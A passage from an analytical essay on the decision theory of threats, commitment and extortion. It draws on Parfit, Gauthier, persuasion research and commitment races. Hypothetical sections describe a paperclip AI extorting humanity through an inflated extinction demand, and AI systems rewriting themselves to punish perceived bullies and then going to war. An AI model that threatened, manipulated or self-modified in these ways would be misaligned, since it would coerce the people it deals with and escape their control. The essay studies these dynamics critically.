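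So the worse the threatened harm, the more accurately the threatener must recognise commitment before a policy of refusal is worth adopting. This conflicts with a common feeling that the most monstrous threats are the ones to stand up to. It is also a problem for the paperclip story. If torture is a million times as bad as making the paperclips, refusal is worthwhile only if the AI misreads no more than about one committed civilisation in a million. It is hard to see how a target could measure a threatener's accuracy that precisely.

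The refuser's loss depends on how often the threatener misreads refusers, not on how often it misreads conceders, and a threatener that loses only 1 from a refusal has good reason to tolerate misreading refusers. Suppose that it misreads 15% of refusers and 1% of conceders. With equal numbers of each, its overall error rate is 8%, which is below 1/11, but the refuser still does worse, with an expected payoff of −15 compared with −9.9 for the conceder.

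Some changes favour refusal. If the threatener does the harm only half the time when a target refuses, the limit rises from 1/11 to 1/6. Alternatively, if conceding once makes the threatener come back twice more for the same amount, the conceder loses 30 instead of 10, and the limit rises to 3/13, or about 23%.

To commit, the target may also have to install a lock, post a bond or give up the chance to negotiate. At an error rate of 5%, a refuser expects −5 and a conceder −9.5, so the commitment is worth 4.5 for each would-be threatener that the target meets. A target that expects to meet only one should give up no more than that to commit. Parfit points out that merely ignoring threats can never leave anyone better off than they started. Ignoring threats is worth most where everybody else makes threats and carries them out, and it gains nothing where nobody does.

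### Threateners that do not respond

A commitment to refuse does not deter threateners who will make the threat whatever they expect the target to do. Such a threatener might be a subordinate following orders, a program that sends a demand and does the damage at a deadline, or somebody who has bound himself to go ahead regardless of what he learns. An irrational threatener can still be deterred. The bomber on Parfit's island irrationally carries out threats that will kill him, but he makes them only when he expects the target to give in, so a commitment to refuse deters him.

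A commitment to refuse turns −10 into −100 each time the target meets a threatener that does not respond to it, provided that conceding would have prevented the harm. If more than a tenth of the threateners a target meets are unresponsive, refusing does worse than conceding even when the others read the commitment perfectly. A smaller share still reduces the margin for error. If 5% are unresponsive, refusing does better only when the other 95% have an error rate below about 4.8%, roughly half the usual limit.

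The obvious fix is to commit to refusing only threats that a refusal could have deterred, but every threatener then has a reason to pose as one who could not have been deterred. Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) discusses a similar exception, for threats that it would be disastrous to ignore. It quotes the philosopher David Gauthier's reply that someone choosing in advance might reasonably think any such qualification would make the disposition to ignore threats less valuable. If Gauthier is right, the best commitment available has no such exceptions, and an agent who makes it will suffer some disasters that a more flexible agent would have avoided.

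### The robber and the drug

In Parfit's best-known example, which he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", a target makes a commitment in the middle of a crime. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold, and threatens to start shooting the man's children, one by one, in five minutes if he doesn't.

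Giving up the gold is dangerous, because the family could describe the robber's car to the police, so he may kill them all before he leaves. Ignoring the threat is also dangerous, because he may kill one child to show that he means it. But the man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some before the robber can stop him. He reels about the room, saying that he loves his children and asking the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks for more. The robber now has no way to get the safe opened, so he can only run.

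The drug can still work when the man takes it after the threat, though this seems to violate the first premise of the argument for commitment. The robber is still free to choose what to do, and once the man is beyond persuasion, shooting a child would gain the robber nothing. If the robber had been bound to carry out any threat he made, like the bomber on the island, drinking the drug would have led to the children's deaths.

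Part of the benefit comes from the man being a poor witness, rather than from his refusal. The robber's other reason to kill the family is to silence the witnesses, and a man in this state is unlikely to note down a number plate. A time lock on the safe would also have put the gold out of reach, but the man would have stayed sober and able to act as a witness.

The man might hurt himself or his children before the drug wears off, though Parfit thinks this risk is small because he has no gun. In the later paper, Parfit says that if the man had to choose a state of mind for the rest of his life, he would do better to stay sane and hand over the gold. A brief commitment is less harmful than a permanent one, but it works here only because the police are on their way. A kidnapper with a month to spare could wait for the drug to wear off.

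### Is it rational to refuse once the threat has come?

Parfit thinks it is clearly rational for the man to take the drug, but that his actions under its influence are still irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality". If he is right, showing that an agent benefits from being committed does not show that refusing is rational once a threat is made.

Gauthier disagreed, arguing that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in the agent's interest to have. He also objected that the man's crazy behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber that threats are pointless. In his 2001 reply, Parfit changes the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man now beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, but neither act does any good. Gauthier's view still implies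 that these acts are rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

A defender of refusal could answer that burning manuscripts is a side effect of the drug, while refusing is what a commitment to refuse is for, so the coconut case is the better test. Gauthier at first accepted that the man on the island should refuse to give up the coconut, and die. He later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. The man could then hand over the coconut once he saw that acquiring it was a mistake. But Parfit supposes that the disposition had saved the man's life earlier, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Under Gauthier's revised view, the man should still refuse, and be blown up in sight of his rescuers. Parfit sees no reason why a past benefit should require this.

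He suggests a further revision on Gauthier's behalf, that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is in the agent's interest. This gives the sensible answer about the coconut, but it does little to show that refusing is rational after deterrence has failed, because by then having the disposition has become a disaster.

The same dispute arose over nuclear deterrence. The philosopher David Lewis thought that intending to retaliate against an attack could be rational, but that retaliating would not be. Gauthier replied that anyone who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit answered that the policy doesn't require those acts, because only the intention deters, and if it succeeds, nobody retaliates. Parfit's answer seems right when the other side can observe an intention but cannot tell whether it would survive an attack. It is less convincing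 when the threatener can predict the act itself, because it would then regard a government that would decide not to retaliate after an attack as uncommitted from the start.

Perhaps an agent can come to refuse threats reliably only by believing that refusal is rational. Parfit accepts that this belief might then be worth acquiring, even through hypnosis, but he denies that its usefulness is evidence that it is true. He credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with an argument that applies here. Suppose the theory that we should always do what is best for ourselves implies that we should believe something incompatible with it. If the theory is true, the belief is false, and if the theory is false, it gives the belief no support.

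Parfit's position has the odd consequence that the man in the robbery cannot avoid acting irrationally. He acts irrationally if he doesn't take the drug, and if he does take it, he acts irrationally later. Parfit argues that this is no objection to a theory of rationality, but the philosopher Joseph Mintoff thinks it is.

Some defenders of functional decision theory have tried to narrow the disagreement. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and proposes treating such theories as theories of commitment. That fits the calculations above, because before the threat arrives, both sides can agree that the choice is between −100*e* and −10(1 − *e*). *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that when a predictor asks what an agent would do in circumstances that may never arise, decision theory starts to become game theory. Refusing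 can then look irrational in the unusual case where the threat comes anyway, even though it is part of a good overall strategy.

How much this matters to a target depends on what binds it to refuse. A bank with a time lock on its vault never has to decide whether refusing a robber is rational, because its staff can't open the vault. But a person whose only protection is his conviction that he ought to refuse has to make that decision himself, and he could lose that protection if Parfit persuaded him.

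## How much the threatener demands, and why a compromise demand can win

The standard threat game has a fixed demand, and meeting it lowers the target's payoff by 10 and raises the threatener's by 20. A real threatener also chooses what to ask for. To study that choice, let the demand be a sum *x* that passes from the target to the threatener, with both players' payoffs in the same units. The harm still lowers the target's payoff by 100, and a refused threat still lowers the threatener's by 1.

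Suppose the harm would lose the target 100, and the threatener knows that the target will concede whenever it would lose less by doing so. The threatener's best demand is then just below 100. This assumes the target is certain that the harm would follow if it refused. The most a target will give up is its limit, so a target that thinks the harm is only 60% likely has a limit of 60.

### When the threatener does not know the limit

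Usually the threatener has to guess. Suppose that, as far as it knows, the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The chance of concession then falls evenly from 1 at a demand of 0 to 0 at a demand of 100, so it equals 1 − *x*/100. The threatener gains *x* from a concession and loses 1 from a refusal, which makes the threat worth, on average,

*x*(1 − *x*/100) − *x*/100 = 0.99*x* − *x*²/100.

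This is highest at *x* = 49.5.

| Demand | Chance of concession | Threatener's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 8.9 |
| 25 | 75% | 18.5 |
| 49.5 | 50.5% | 24.5 |
| 75 | 25% | 18.0 |
| 90 | 10% | 8.1 |
| 99 | 1% | 0 |

If the threatener raised its demand from 49.5 by one unit, it would collect 1 more from the 50.5% of targets that concede, an average gain of about 0.5 per target. But another 1% of targets would refuse. For each of those, the threatener would lose the 49.5 it would have collected, plus 1 for doing the harm, so the average loss is also about 0.5 per target.

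A threatener should demand less the more it stands to lose from a refusal. If it loses *c* when a threat is refused, its best demand is (100 − *c*)/2, which falls from 50 when *c* is 0 to 40 when *c* is 20.

The best demand is close to half of the harm, whether the target owns ten million or only a hundred. This result does not depend on fairness. An equal-split demand, a fixed demand for half of what is being divided, needs a different justification.

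A middle demand wins here because the limits are evenly spread. If every target is fairly frightened, with limits between 80 and 100, the threatener should ask for 80, which all of them will pay. If the targets are sceptical, with limits between 0 and 20, it should ask for 9.5. A middle demand does especially badly when targets are divided. If half would pay up to 10 and half up to 90, a demand of 90 is worth 44.5 on average and a demand of 50 only 24.5, because everyone who would pay 50 would also pay 90. If fewer than about 12% of targets have the high limit, the best demand drops straight from 90 to 10.

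Haggling over prices involves a similar trade-off. *Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2023) measured it in more than 26 million eBay negotiations. Lower offers from buyers reduced the sale price linearly, but the risk of no sale followed a curve with several bends. Some offers therefore reduced the price substantially with an unusually low risk of losing the deal. A threatener facing a similar curve would look for demands like these, which need not be near the middle of the range.

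### Committed refusers and the size of the demand

Now let a share *f* of targets be committed to refusing everything, while the other targets' limits are spread evenly as before. The threat is worth

(1 − *f*)(1 − *x*/100)(*x* + 1) − 1.

The share of refusers only scales the part of this expression that depends on the demand, so the best demand is still 49.5 whether *f* is 0 or 90%. A committed refuser refuses whether the demand is 5 or 50, so the threatener gains nothing from refusers by asking for less.

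The refusers change whether the threat is worth making. At a demand of 49.5, the threat's value falls from 24.5 with no refusers to about 11.8 when half of all targets refuse, and it reaches zero when about 96% do. If the threatener loses 20 instead of 1 when a threat is refused, the value reaches zero when only about 44% refuse.

Targets that commit to a low limit, rather than to total refusal, bring the demand down. If the threatener knows that 30% of targets will pay up to 20 and never more, it does slightly better by demanding 20 than by demanding 49.5. Uncommitted targets then pay less. So a population may face smaller demands if some of its members reliably pay a little than if those same members reliably pay nothing.

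### Asking for too much on purpose

A threatener might also make an extreme demand to improve its chances of getting a smaller one. In the April 2025 story about the paperclip AI, the AI gets people to make paperclips, then demands that they sterilise everyone, die out and turn every atom into paperclips. It predicted that demanding extinction would make people more likely to comply, because making paperclips without going extinct would then look like a middle ground. Usually, people agree to extinction as well.

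The post gives no evidence for this prediction, whose two halves are hard to reconcile. Both can hold only if people are unsure whether the AI would settle for paperclips. If they knew it would, they would have no reason to accept extinction, and if they knew it would not, they would have no middle ground to choose. Their uncertainty is odd, because in the story they have read the AI's code.

An extreme opening demand should not change how a target with fixed preferences responds to a lower one. A target that sees a 40% chance of suffering a harm of 100 if it refuses expects to lose 40, so it turns down a demand for 50. If the threatener opens with 90 and then comes down to 50, the target is still comparing 50 with 40 and should refuse. Most theories of choice include a principle called regularity, under which adding an option can't make people more likely to pick one that was already there.

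The tactic can work on a target that habitually splits the difference. If such a target starts from 0 and the threatener asks for 50, they settle at 25, so a threatener who wants 50 should ask for 100. De Clippel and Eliaz's *Reason-Based Choice* (2012) connects the appeal of middle options to a procedure called fallback bargaining. Both sides rank the possible outcomes and move down their lists together until one outcome has come up on both. If the only options are "pay 0" and "pay 50", each side's first choice is the other's last, so the procedure ends in a tie. Adding "pay 90" makes "pay 50" the second choice of both sides, so it wins.

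A target may also treat the opening demand as information. If it thinks only a dangerous threatener would ask for 90, it may raise its estimate of the chance of harm from 40% to 55%, which makes a later demand for 50 worth accepting. This inference is sound only if threateners who mean it ask for more than bluffers do. A high demand is no harder to make than a low one, so bluffers can easily copy them.

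A threatener that says "90 or else" and then accepts 50 also shows that its first threat was empty. A target that notices this may well again lower its estimate of how likely the threatener is to follow through. A threatener that has truly bound itself to 90 can't retreat at all.

### Large favours and small ones

Psychologists call this tactic the door-in-the-face technique, or rejection-then-retreat, and have mostly studied it with favours. Robert Cialdini and his colleagues published the classic experiments in 1975. In one of them, which Oliver Genschow describes in *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time?*, researchers asked 72 students at Arizona State University to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. They first asked some of the students to mentor a child at a detention centre for two hours a week for at least two years. After refusing that, 54% agreed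 to the zoo trip, compared with 33% of students who heard only the zoo request. The figure was also 33% among students who first heard another small request, which suggests that merely asking twice does not help. If the groups were equal in size, 13 of 24 students agreed after refusing the large request, compared with 8 of 24 in each of the other groups, a difference of five students.

A much larger test gave similar results. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021), Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment with 410 people on the University of Cologne campus. After refusing the large request, 51% agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 38% of those who heard only the zoo request and 30% of those who first heard another small request. A gap as large as that between 51% and 38% would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. The analysis left out people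 who accepted the large request, so it probably understates what the tactic gains. But FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, a record of replications of the 1975 study, lists no other replication.

People who agree to a request may not carry it out. When Feeley and colleagues pooled earlier studies, the correlation between the door-in-the-face technique and people's behaviour was only 0.126, according to the University at Buffalo (2012). Medical Xpress' *Famous 'door-in-the-face' persuasion strategy results in verbal, but not behavioral compliance* (2012) described this correlation as statistically insignificant, unlike the effect on what people said they would do. This gap may be smaller for threats, since a target that agrees but doesn't comply still faces the threatened harm.

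If the Cologne result carried over in full to the example with evenly spread limits, the share of targets who concede to a demand for 49.5 would rise by 13 percentage points, raising the threatener's average payoff from 24.5 to about 31. The extreme opening demand would be worthwhile unless it made more than about a fifth of targets so angry that they refused everything.

The door-in-the-face effect probably doesn't carry over in full to threats. Cialdini attributed it to reciprocity, with people seeing the smaller request as a concession and feeling that they owe one in return. Few people would feel they owed anything to a robber who lowered his demand from all their money to half of it. Refusing a good cause can also change how people see themselves. UT News' *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes research in which people who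 tend to think abstractly rated themselves as more selfish after rejecting an extreme request than concrete thinkers did. Refusing an extortionist is unlikely to make anyone feel selfish.

### Middle options in shops

Research on shopping tests the claim about a middle ground more directly, because nobody has to retreat. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) had 372 students choose between products that differed on two features. On average, a product's share of choices was 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option, a pattern known as the compromise effect. The difference was statistically significant in 9 of 11 cases.

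An extreme option can make the middle one more popular even when the extreme one is not for sale. Students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2% chance of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4% chance. When the list also described an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6% chance, which put the 14-hour battery in the middle, 60% chose the 14-hour battery. When it was not in the middle, 34% did. An extreme demand that nobody expects the target to meet is rather like the unavailable battery.

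Unlike the 16-hour battery, which is better than the others in one respect, a demand for 90 is usually just worse than a demand for 50, because meeting either one brings the same safety. Simonson also tested this kind of option. When students chose between a $1.90 beer and a better one at $2.80, 31% took the cheaper beer. After he added a $2.20 beer that was no better than the $1.90 one, the share of the $1.90 beer rose to 43%. Researchers call this the attraction effect, and it seems to fit better than the compromise effect when a threatener offers the same safety for either of two amounts.

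Later work supports both effects but makes their size look less certain. Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha analysed 142 experimental observations in *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) and found that people do choose middle options more often, but how much more depends greatly on how researchers set up the choice. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that adding an option reliably changes how one existing option does relative to another, but that the attraction and compromise effects only weakly increase an option's share of all choices. That weak increase matters to a shop that wants to sell the middle product, because the new extreme product may take some of its customers, but it matters less to a threatener, who is happy with either concession and only needs fewer refusals. If adding a larger demand makes people choose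 the smaller concession more often relative to refusing, the share of refusals must fall.

A threatener might also make a large demand look reasonable by listing it with several outrageous ones. In nine studies with 9,671 participants, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that people choose objectively more extreme options from larger sets, because each extreme option seems less extreme when there are others like it.

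Simonson expected the compromise effect when people are unsure how much each feature matters to them. Targets of threats are often in that position, because they have to weigh money against a risk they can't measure. In this respect threats resemble purchases more than favours. But a target that considers it wrong to pay extortionists is not making that trade-off, so offering it a choice of prices should not change its answer. It is also unclear whether a manager who must defend the payment to a board would be more drawn to the middle demand. In Simonson's pilot study, expecting to justify a choice strengthened the compromise effect, but in the larger study the difference was only 2.6 points and not significant.

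### Opening offers in negotiations

Negotiations, like threats, can end without an agreement. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Negotiators who opened with an ambitious offer got better terms than those who opened moderately, by 1.14 standard deviations, but they reached fewer deals, an effect of 0.42 standard deviations.

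These figures probably overstate the benefits of ambitious openings. Journals tend to publish striking results, and one correction for this bias cut the effect on terms to 0.56, with a margin of error that just included zero. The effect on lost deals was more robust. Terms can also be measured only when the parties reach an agreement. By that measure, a demand for 90 in the example with evenly spread limits looks far better than one for 49.5, because the measure leaves out the 90% of targets that refuse the higher demand. Finally, 366 of the 374 results came from laboratory experiments, classroom exercises or written scenarios, where a failed negotiation does little harm.

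Part of the benefit comes from anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just heard. In two further experiments with 2,121 participants, Petrowsky and colleagues found that a high asking price worked mainly by making people think of reasons the price might be right. Someone buying a pharmaceutical plant, for example, can think of its good features. The target of a ransom demand has no good features to consider, but a high demand might make them dwell on how terrible the harm would be.

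Anger explained the lost deals. People who receive threats are presumably angry before they hear the demand, so an extreme one may make them refuse more readily than a buyer would. But they also have a stronger reason to accept despite their anger, because they risk losing more than a purchase if they refuse.

According to Leuphana University Lüneburg's *Study on successful negotiation on the Internet published* (2023), eBay buyers and sellers do not usually meet in the middle of their opening bids. *Study reveals ideal first offer* (2023) reports that final prices are closer to the buyer's first offer than to the seller's asking price. An opening position can therefore matter a great deal even when the two sides don't split the difference. But eBay buyers chose their own offers, and some may have bid low because they could tell the seller was keen to sell, so the data can't show how much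 of the low price was due to the offer itself.

### A limit fixed in advance

A target can protect itself from all of these effects by deciding how it will respond to each possible demand before it hears one. A target with a limit of 40 will refuse a demand for 50, and one with a limit of 60 will accept it, whether the threatener opened at 50 or came down from 90. The threatener gains nothing from an extreme opening because the target's answer depends only on the current demand.

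A high opening demand can still anchor a target that has set a ceiling on what it will pay. In one of Petrowsky and colleagues' experiments, participants could pay at most $25 million for a pharmaceutical plant, and the seller opened at between $21 million and $36 million. Higher openings led to higher counteroffers, because the participants had room to haggle below the ceiling. To avoid this, a target must also fix its counteroffers in advance, perhaps by giving a lawyer written instructions and staying out of the negotiation.

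The target must also stop revising its estimate of the harm when it hears the demand, which means ignoring some real information. If threateners who ask for 90 are more dangerous, a target that fixed its limit at 40 will sometimes suffer harm it would have paid to avoid.

Choosing the limit is also difficult. A threatener that learns the target will pay up to 40 will demand 40, and has a good reason to make the threat. A limit of 0 is the commitment to refuse. A small limit can deter threats just as well if they are expensive to make. If the threatener must spend 4 whatever the target does, a known limit of 3 makes the threat unprofitable, and the target can still pay 2 to someone who was going to threaten it regardless.

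Before running the simulation, the civilisation in the paperclip story could have committed to making up to a million paperclips and doing nothing else. The AI would still have got its million, but mentioning extinction would not have gained it any more.

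## What happens when the threatener commits as well

In an imaginary city, nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion. A newly elected mayor has secrets that several people would like to exploit, so on his first day in office he has himself hypnotized on a live broadcast never to give in to blackmail. The would-be blackmailers give up. The next mayor plans to do the same, but on election night he receives a video of the local crime boss being hypnotized too. The boss will now blackmail the new mayor even if the mayor can no longer give in.

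The boss deliberately made himself unresponsive to refusal because mayors had started to commit. He is bound more tightly than the threatener in the standard threat game, who still chooses whether to make the threat and so leaves known refusers alone. The mayor gets −100 if he goes ahead with his own hypnosis and −10 if he stays uncommitted and pays.

### Fixed and conditional programs

The conflict is easier to analyse if each side is a computer program that can run the other side's program before it decides. A fixed program makes the same choice whatever the other would do, so the boss's always threatens and the mayor's always refuses. The boss's conditional program runs the mayor's program to check whether he would concede, and threatens only if he would. The mayor's conditional program runs the boss's program to check whether the boss would threaten a mayor who refuses. It concedes if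 so and refuses otherwise.

| Boss's program | Mayor's program | What happens | Mayor | Boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Threat, refusal and harm | −100 | −1 |
| Fixed | Conditional | Threat and concession | −10 | +20 |
| Conditional | Fixed | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | Conditional | Neither program finishes | – | – |

A fixed program beats a conditional one, whichever side has it. When both programs are conditional, the boss's runs the mayor's, which runs the boss's again, and so on forever.

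Real programs would have a time limit and a default move. Suppose the mayor's program stops after one second and refuses by default, while the boss's stops after ten seconds and threatens by default. The boss's program then has time to find that the mayor's will refuse, so it makes no threat. If the limits are swapped, the mayor's program finds that the boss's will threaten, and it concedes. The program with the shorter time limit wins because its default works like a fixed move.

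Programs that read each other can solve some problems very well. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself gives both players a safe way to cooperate. Anthony DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that this works because the players agree on which outcome they want. The boss and the mayor want different outcomes, and a better way of reading programs won't change that.

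### The symmetry objection

A target that commits to refusing ignores the threatener's strategy because a target open to influence gets exploited. But the threatener has the same reason to ignore the target's strategy. The argument that committed agents beat uncommitted ones therefore applies to both sides, and if both follow it, they end up in the top row of the table.

A popular piece of advice about bargaining is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This solves the problem if the other side will work out their best response to your policy. DiGiovanni questions whether they will, since you didn't choose your policy as a best response to theirs, and they may have reasoned the same way.

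The advice also works if nearly everyone follows it, and perhaps very capable agents would all come to bargain the same way. DiGiovanni doubts that they would, for three reasons. Agents may have to make important commitments before they become very capable. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a situation differently or notice different evidence. And no method of bargaining is best against everyone, so agents that have met different opponents, or expect to, may settle on different methods.

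The two sides can have equally good arguments but very different amounts at stake. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the boss gets his concession when both programs are conditional. The boss then averages +10 and the mayor −5.

| | Fixed mayor | Conditional mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed boss | Boss −1, mayor −100 | Boss +20, mayor −10 |
| Conditional boss | Boss 0, mayor 0 | Boss +10, mayor −5 |

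This is a lopsided version of Chicken. Each side wants to be fixed if the other is conditional, and conditional if the other is fixed. If the boss doesn't know which kind of mayor he faces, he should be fixed if the chance that the mayor is conditional is above 1/11, or about 9%. The mayor should be fixed only if the chance that the boss is fixed is below 1/19, or about 5%. The boss can take more risk because a collision lowers his payoff by only 1. If it lowered his payoff by 100, he would need to be about 91% sure that the mayor was conditional.

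### Does anything favour the target?

Committed threateners might still be rarer than committed refusers, for several reasons. A boss who threatens known refusers loses a little each time, and does it only so that other mayors will see he is committed and give in. A mayor who refuses all threats loses nothing unless someone threatens him. Committed threateners also come into conflict with each other, while committed refusers can coexist indefinitely.

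DiGiovanni accepts a version of this point. He expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because more kinds of agents will accept them, and he notes that evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetrical ideas of fairness. But some agents may have unusual values or little to lose, and might find the risk of conflict worth taking. In the example above, the mayor should stop being fixed if more than about 5% of bosses are fixed, so even a small minority of them can make being fixed a mistake.

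Targets could also cooperate with one another. The boss stops gaining from being fixed when more than ten in eleven mayors are fixed refusers, so the mayors could all agree to undergo hypnosis. But this requires nearly all of them to take part, and each would rather let the others take the risk. They may do better by agreeing to retaliate jointly whenever a boss carries out a threat. If this raises his loss from 1 to 51, he gains from being fixed only if he thinks the mayor is more than 84% likely to be conditional, so about one fixed refuser in every six mayors is enough to deter him.

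Joint punishment has the same weakness as individual refusal, because a boss can commit to a threat before he learns about the mayors' agreement, or without caring about it. Its advantage is that targets outnumber threateners in most places, and a group of them can create a police force, which a single target can't. That seems a better reason for optimism than anything in the logic of commitment.

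### What "first" means

People often sum up this kind of conflict as "whoever commits first wins". In an online debate in 2010, the standard example was a baron who blackmails a countess. Once he has committed to revealing her secret unless she pays, it is too late for her to commit to refusing.

One participant objected that committing "first" has no meaning. On this view, if an agent's program determines everything it will ever do, then it was always going to refuse or always going to pay, and making a commitment only tells others which it will do.

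The reply was that the order in which people learn of commitments matters, not the dates on which they make them. Suppose the baron binds himself in January and the countess in March, but his letter doesn't reach her until April. Committing earlier gains him nothing, because she didn't know about his commitment when she made hers. If the letter had arrived in February, she would have known that refusing meant exposure, and paying would have looked like her best choice. An agent commits first in the relevant sense if it binds itself before learning of the other side's commitment, and the other side learns of this while still free to respond.

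Others in the debate thought the countess didn't need to make her vow in time, because whenever she wished she had committed earlier, she could act as if she had. This is the reasoning of functional decision theory, and the same objection applies to it as to the hypnotised mayor. The baron can also act as if he had committed earlier, and he can adopt a policy of ignoring countesses who do this.

An agent can also avoid learning about the other's commitment. A driver in Chicken who wears a blindfold can't see the other driver throw away the steering wheel, so throwing it away doesn't influence him. If both drivers wear blindfolds and know it, neither has any reason to throw away the wheel. Each still has to decide whether to swerve, and must guess what the other will do.

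In *Commitment and Extortion*, Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) ask whether committing early helps when the order is fixed and every commitment is unbreakable. Committing early to a single action can be a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who must commit to rock loses to paper. But a player who can commit to a rule, such as "whatever you choose, I choose what beats it", always wins. They prove that committing first never hurts in any two-player game with conditional commitments of this kind.

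Threats are also conditional commitments. In one example, a player secures a payoff of 3 by promising one response if the opponent cooperates and threatening another if the opponent doesn't. The threatened response would leave both players with 0. An unconditional commitment would have got the player at most 2.

The result fails with three players. In another example, two players want the same outcomes and a third wants something else. If the weaker of the two allies commits first, the third player can hold both allies to a payoff of 1 each. If the stronger ally commits first and the weaker one last, the allies get 2 each. A target with a powerful friend may therefore do better by waiting for the friend to commit. Most of the danger comes from how the order of commitments is decided, which Harrenstein and colleagues leave open. The boss and the mayor would both like to be first, and if neither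 learns of the other's commitment in time, both will commit as if they were first.

### Commitment races

If committing first is so valuable, each side has an incentive to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo described this race in a 2019 post, *The Commitment Races problem*, about agents that judge every option purely by its expected consequences. He writes that such agents are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation is worth more to them. Whoever commits first can largely control what the others do, so they race to limit their own options before somebody else does.

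The race to commit is dangerous because the agents commit while they still know very little. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each think about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and punish bullies. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Because their standards differ, they go to war when they meet years later.

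Both solutions are reasonable definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose the two systems must divide $100, and the second can't use more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each system two thirds of its maximum, which is about $67 for the first and $33 for the second. If each system favours the definition that gives it more, the first demands $67 and the second demands $50, about $117 in total, and each sincerely believes the other is demanding too much.

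The agents would be better off collectively if all of them thought longer before committing, but an individual agent might prefer to stop thinking before it learns anything that would weaken its position. By thinking about its opponent, an agent may work out that the opponent has probably committed to an aggressive demand. The agent then has a reason to yield, and an opponent that expects this has a reason to make the aggressive demand.

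An agent that lets what it learns affect its choice can always avoid a collision, but others can manipulate it by controlling what it learns. An agent that ignores what it learns is safe from manipulation but risks colliding with others like it. This trade-off is hard to escape. Learning everything and then deciding which information to use doesn't help, because that decision would depend on what the agent had learned.

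People seldom get into such races, partly because they are bad at binding themselves. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but couldn't do it. Software that can rewrite its own code might be able to carry out such a threat. Kokotajlo describes his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", and he is not certain that the problem is big.

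Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet an opponent who appears committed. If he considers $5 of a $10 pie fair and someone demands $6, he would concede only with a probability low enough that the other person gains nothing by demanding $6. His response doesn't depend on who committed first, so agents who all respond this way have no reason to race.

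Yudkowsky's reply shows that racing isn't inevitable, since an agent gains little from committing early if it expects few others to give in. But the reply depends on the other side adjusting to his policy, which DiGiovanni questions. An opponent could decide to punish anyone whose idea of a fair share differs from its own, hoping Yudkowsky would adjust. Both sides could then follow coherent policies and still destroy much of what they are bargaining over. Kokotajlo partly agreed with Yudkowsky. He expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle such situations well, but he isn't confident that the AI systems people build will be rational in that sense.

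### A solution withdrawn within days

The April 2025 post with the paperclip story proposed a way out of commitment races. It argued that there is no hurry, because an agent only needs to commit before it simulates its opponents and reads their commitments, and it can postpone that for as long as it likes. Both sides can therefore think carefully and commit to moderate demands before looking at each other. The post also proposed penalties for overlapping demands, so that a small misjudgement would waste only a little of what they were dividing.

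A day after publishing, the author was less sure that the solution worked and put the chance at 75%. An agent thinking carefully about what to commit to might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be influenced by the opponent's threat. A more serious problem emerged three days later. Suppose an agent has committed to refusing unfair demands but considers one exception, which is to yield to an opponent that irrevocably committed to an unfair demand without foreseeing that anyone would make this exception.

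The exception spares the agent a disastrous collision, and it can't encourage anyone to make unfair demands, because it doesn't apply to anyone who was counting on it. But if every careful agent adds the exception, opponents that commit in ignorance win every time. Committing early and thoughtlessly then becomes the winning strategy again, as long as the opponent doesn't know that it is.

One response is that the agent should consider whoever decided to commit its opponent, not just the opponent itself. If people can gain by creating stubborn and ignorant agents, stubborn agents that look ignorant will become more common, and a careful agent should suspect any it meets. The author found this fairly persuasive, but wasn't sure that a refusal could influence decision-makers too simple to predict it.

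The payoffs in the standard threat game show roughly how suspicious a target should be. If a target expects to meet one threatener that really did bind itself in ignorance, conceding to that threatener saves the target 90. But if the exception also attracts impostors, the target concedes 10 to each, so the exception benefits the target only if there are fewer than nine impostors. A target should probably make the exception if it can reliably recognise ignorance. Otherwise it is in the position Gauthier described, where any qualification makes the policy of ignoring threats less valuable. Even when the exception is worth making, it rewards ignorance, so the author was right to lose confidence in a solution that depended on everyone thinking carefully.

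### Economic models of incompatible commitments

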